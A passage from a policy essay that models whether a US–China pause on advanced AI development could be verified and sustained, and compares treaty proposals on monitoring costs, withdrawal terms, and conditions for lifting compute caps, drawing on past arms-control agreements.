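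Monitoring at rate *m* takes 27*m* points from each country, and each gains only 1.5 points by cooperating instead of racing. A country will therefore accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
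| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring closely enough to deter cheating would cost more than either country gains from the agreement, so both would do better by racing. Even before then, either a deal or a race is possible in the model, because each country will race if it expects the other to.

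At the start of the pause, this monitoring has only a 32% chance of catching a cheating country in time. That is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but not enough to reassure a nervous government. To cut a cheating country's chance of success to 5%, the countries would need about 0.25 findings a month. Each would lose 6.7 points as a result, more than four times what it gains from cooperating.

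### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the deal can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 60% of the control in a race | 2.9 |
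| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |
| Getting from 0 to 1 takes 36 months | 19.1 |

Gan's example assumes a 36-month pause. It stops applying at month 31.8 because by then a cheat could no longer catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. The deal does not collapse at that point.

Shared safety research makes cooperation safer, so each country is willing to pay for more monitoring. A deal is harder when the rivals are evenly matched. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, because its own research doesn't slow as the gap closes. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

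All the payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. Changing them can change the answer completely. In his simulation of AI development, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, twice the risk in the game. If governments believed that figure, a country that caught another cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting, because joining a race would be so dangerous. Its threat to restart would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the deal could then hold only until month 10.4.

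The dates also depend on treating any temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the frozen leader. But if the leader restarts after 36 months as planned, it still reaches the top level first, in month 39.6. A government that cared only about reaching the top level first would have much less to fear from this kind of cheating.

The most important assumption for a treaty is that the secret project's compute grows along with everyone else's. If inspectors controlled all new chips and the project had only a fixed hidden stock, the time it needed to catch up would stop shrinking, unless better algorithms made up for the missing chips. Controls on new chips therefore limit the size of a hidden project and preserve the time available to respond to it.

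### Why slowing down alone can raise the risk

If the leading country slows down while the other keeps racing, the follower can catch up just as AI becomes most dangerous. Two countries then have very powerful systems instead of one, and in Gan's model the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader.

| What the leader does | Risk of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
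| Slows down to stay under a monthly risk limit | 97% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% |
| Limits research to 5% of its compute and spends 25% on safety | 41% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and does safety research | 29% |

The risk limit cuts the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models cuts it to 68%. But both slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are strongest, so the follower catches up when AI is more dangerous. An early pause also lets the follower catch up, but at a level where AI is less dangerous, and the leader then moves ahead again with more safety knowledge.

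The rule about older models resembles Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. Gan's result suggests that a government should check what a rival would do during the wait, but it doesn't show that Amodei's rule would raise the risk, because Gan doesn't test that rule.

These percentages assume that the danger ends everywhere when the first country reaches the top level, perhaps because it stops the other's project. If the follower carries on instead, the risk is 99% with a race and 94% with the 12-month pause. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7% if the danger ends everywhere and to 79% if the follower carries on. In the model, a pause therefore does little unless somebody also makes the follower's AI safe or stops its development.

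### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Plan A's pause runs from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows. Slower compute growth would make a longer pause workable. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months and nothing else changed, Gan's equation for the follower would put the last workable date at about month 42. Halving the cost of monitoring as well would extend it to about month 75, long enough to cover the pause.

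Other features of Plan A make its pause harder to sustain. The pause starts when AI matches top human experts, whereas Gan's starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, so a cheater under Plan A would begin with much better tools. Plan A also deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up, and once they are level, any secret progress immediately puts a cheater ahead. Gan finds that a deal could still hold if a country needed a 12-month lead to win, but only until month 12.4.

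The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade. This conflicts with Gan's dates mainly because the AI Futures Project expects the two countries to find nearly all existing chips and control new ones. If they can, a five-year pause is plausible in both analyses. Otherwise, the countries would need much better monitoring each year or would have to end the pause earlier.

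### Conditions for lifting the limits

A treaty can end because it has achieved its purpose or because a member abandons it. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties and found that none defines the conditions under which its purpose is achieved. Most only set rules for how a member may leave. An AI treaty needs more than exit rules, since its supporters mostly want to lift the limits once AI is safe.

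Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a compute cap. This table shows his ratings, and the last column gives the main problem with each condition.

| Condition | Tracks the real danger | Easy to check | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Companies can prepare to race on the day |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Today's AI may be safe when the next generation isn't |
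| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | The project still needs its own rules on when to proceed |
| Progress in safety and readiness | High | Medium | Experts disagree about what counts |

Safety tests are the most direct way to decide when the agreement should end, but developers will work hard to pass them whether or not their AI is safe. In one trial that Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that lifted its limits after the first result would have done so too soon.

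Incident counts can also be manipulated. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage incidents, and one database already attributes 211 of the 370 incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors.

Scher and colleagues suggest a longer list: years of success in solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a cautious global project. They leave the details open. Finke would also set the details later, but by a deadline. His treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

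Governments could lift the cap in stages, tripling it at each step and studying the new models for six months before the next. Going from MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP to 10^26 would take five steps, or two and a half years. Governments could stop if a model failed its tests.

### Who decides, and what happens if they disagree

Finke considers letting a council of experts decide when the agreement ends but prefers to leave the decision with governments. A council might care more about extinction while a government cared more about unemployment, and few governments would let outsiders set their priorities. Under Plan A, the US and China would decide together, and the pause would continue if researchers still hadn't solved alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve it even in a decade.

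When the members disagree, the outcome depends on the treaty's default. Under Finke's plan, the treaty ends unless they agree to extend it, so a government that wants to race can end it by rejecting every proposal for five years. MIRI's treaty has no end date and requires unanimous consent for major changes, so any one government can keep the limits by refusing to change them. Anyone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility should prefer MIRI's default, but governments that are unsure may sign only if the treaty has an end date. One compromise would let the research restrictions expire first, since they intrude most on people's freedom, and keep the compute cap until both countries agreed to raise it.

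The two plans also differ over withdrawal. Finke would let a member leave with four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the treaty catching up. He chose four months because somebody could build a large data centre in that time. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. MIRI's draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking machines. The country would remain a legitimate target for protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence. A government might well think these terms give it no right to leave at all, and the US and China could probably ignore them.

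### How START, the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal ended

| Agreement | In force | Terms for ending it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15 years, with possible extensions; six months' notice to leave | It ran its full term |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 10 years plus up to five; three months' notice | Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the treaty expired |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | No end date; six months' notice | The US withdrew |
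| Iran nuclear deal | From 2016; the US left in 2018 | Some limits ended on fixed dates | Iran exceeded the limits after the US left |

START I is the best precedent for a planned ending. The Soviet Union collapsed before the treaty took effect, but Russia still complied with it. New START had good inspections, but Russia still suspended its participation during the war in Ukraine, a conflict unrelated to whether either side was counting warheads correctly.

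The ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles so that neither side could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. George W. Bush withdrew the US because he wanted defences against terrorists and hostile states, a threat the treaty's negotiators hadn't foreseen in 1972. The US followed the exit terms, and no immediate crisis with Russia followed. An AI treaty could face the same problem of a new threat from outside the agreement if a third country started to catch up.

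The Iran nuclear deal is the most worrying precedent for an agreement that depends on verification. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, little more than two years after it took effect, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. Under the deal's "snapback" rule, any major participant could start a process that restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no country could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025. Drafters of an AI treaty could borrow it by making chip licences lapse after a serious complaint unless the members voted to renew them.

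Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a country is breaking its promises but can't give it a reason to keep them as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. History supports him, since the US left both the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal under presidents who hadn't signed them. Any five-year pause will include at least one American presidential election. Partly for this reason, *Introducing Plan A* recommends that governments finish the work they need the deal for within a decade or two. Legislators could also make a new president less likely to leave by passing the limits into national law, because repealing a law takes another vote.

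### A limit that never ends

A treaty could also stay in force after it was no longer needed. The agency that enforces it would lose staff, money and power if it ended. Companies with approved models would have no new competitors while it lasted, and a government could use its inspectors to watch political opponents. Finke warns that some of them might work to keep the limits after AI had become safe. If the treaty required a particular country to join a global project before the limits could end, that country could refuse to join until it got whatever it wanted.

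Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They reply that an unrestricted race would be worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a good argument against such a race, but governments could still abuse the treaty's powers. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting those powers to a narrow purpose, making their use public and giving several countries a say in them.

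Those safeguards work best against a single government that abuses its position. They are much weaker if the US and Chinese governments both find the limits convenient, since under either plan they could together stop everyone else's AI from advancing. Other members could reduce this danger by insisting that the cap also apply to military and intelligence agencies, and that outside scientists be free to test the approved models and publish what they find.

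As a further check, national legislatures could make the law that lets officials inspect data centres and question researchers expire every three years unless they renew it after a public report on how officials have used these powers. A legislature might end the powers too early, which would put the whole treaty at risk. To avoid a sudden gap, the law could allow chip inspections to continue for another year while governments negotiate a replacement, but end the power to question researchers immediately.
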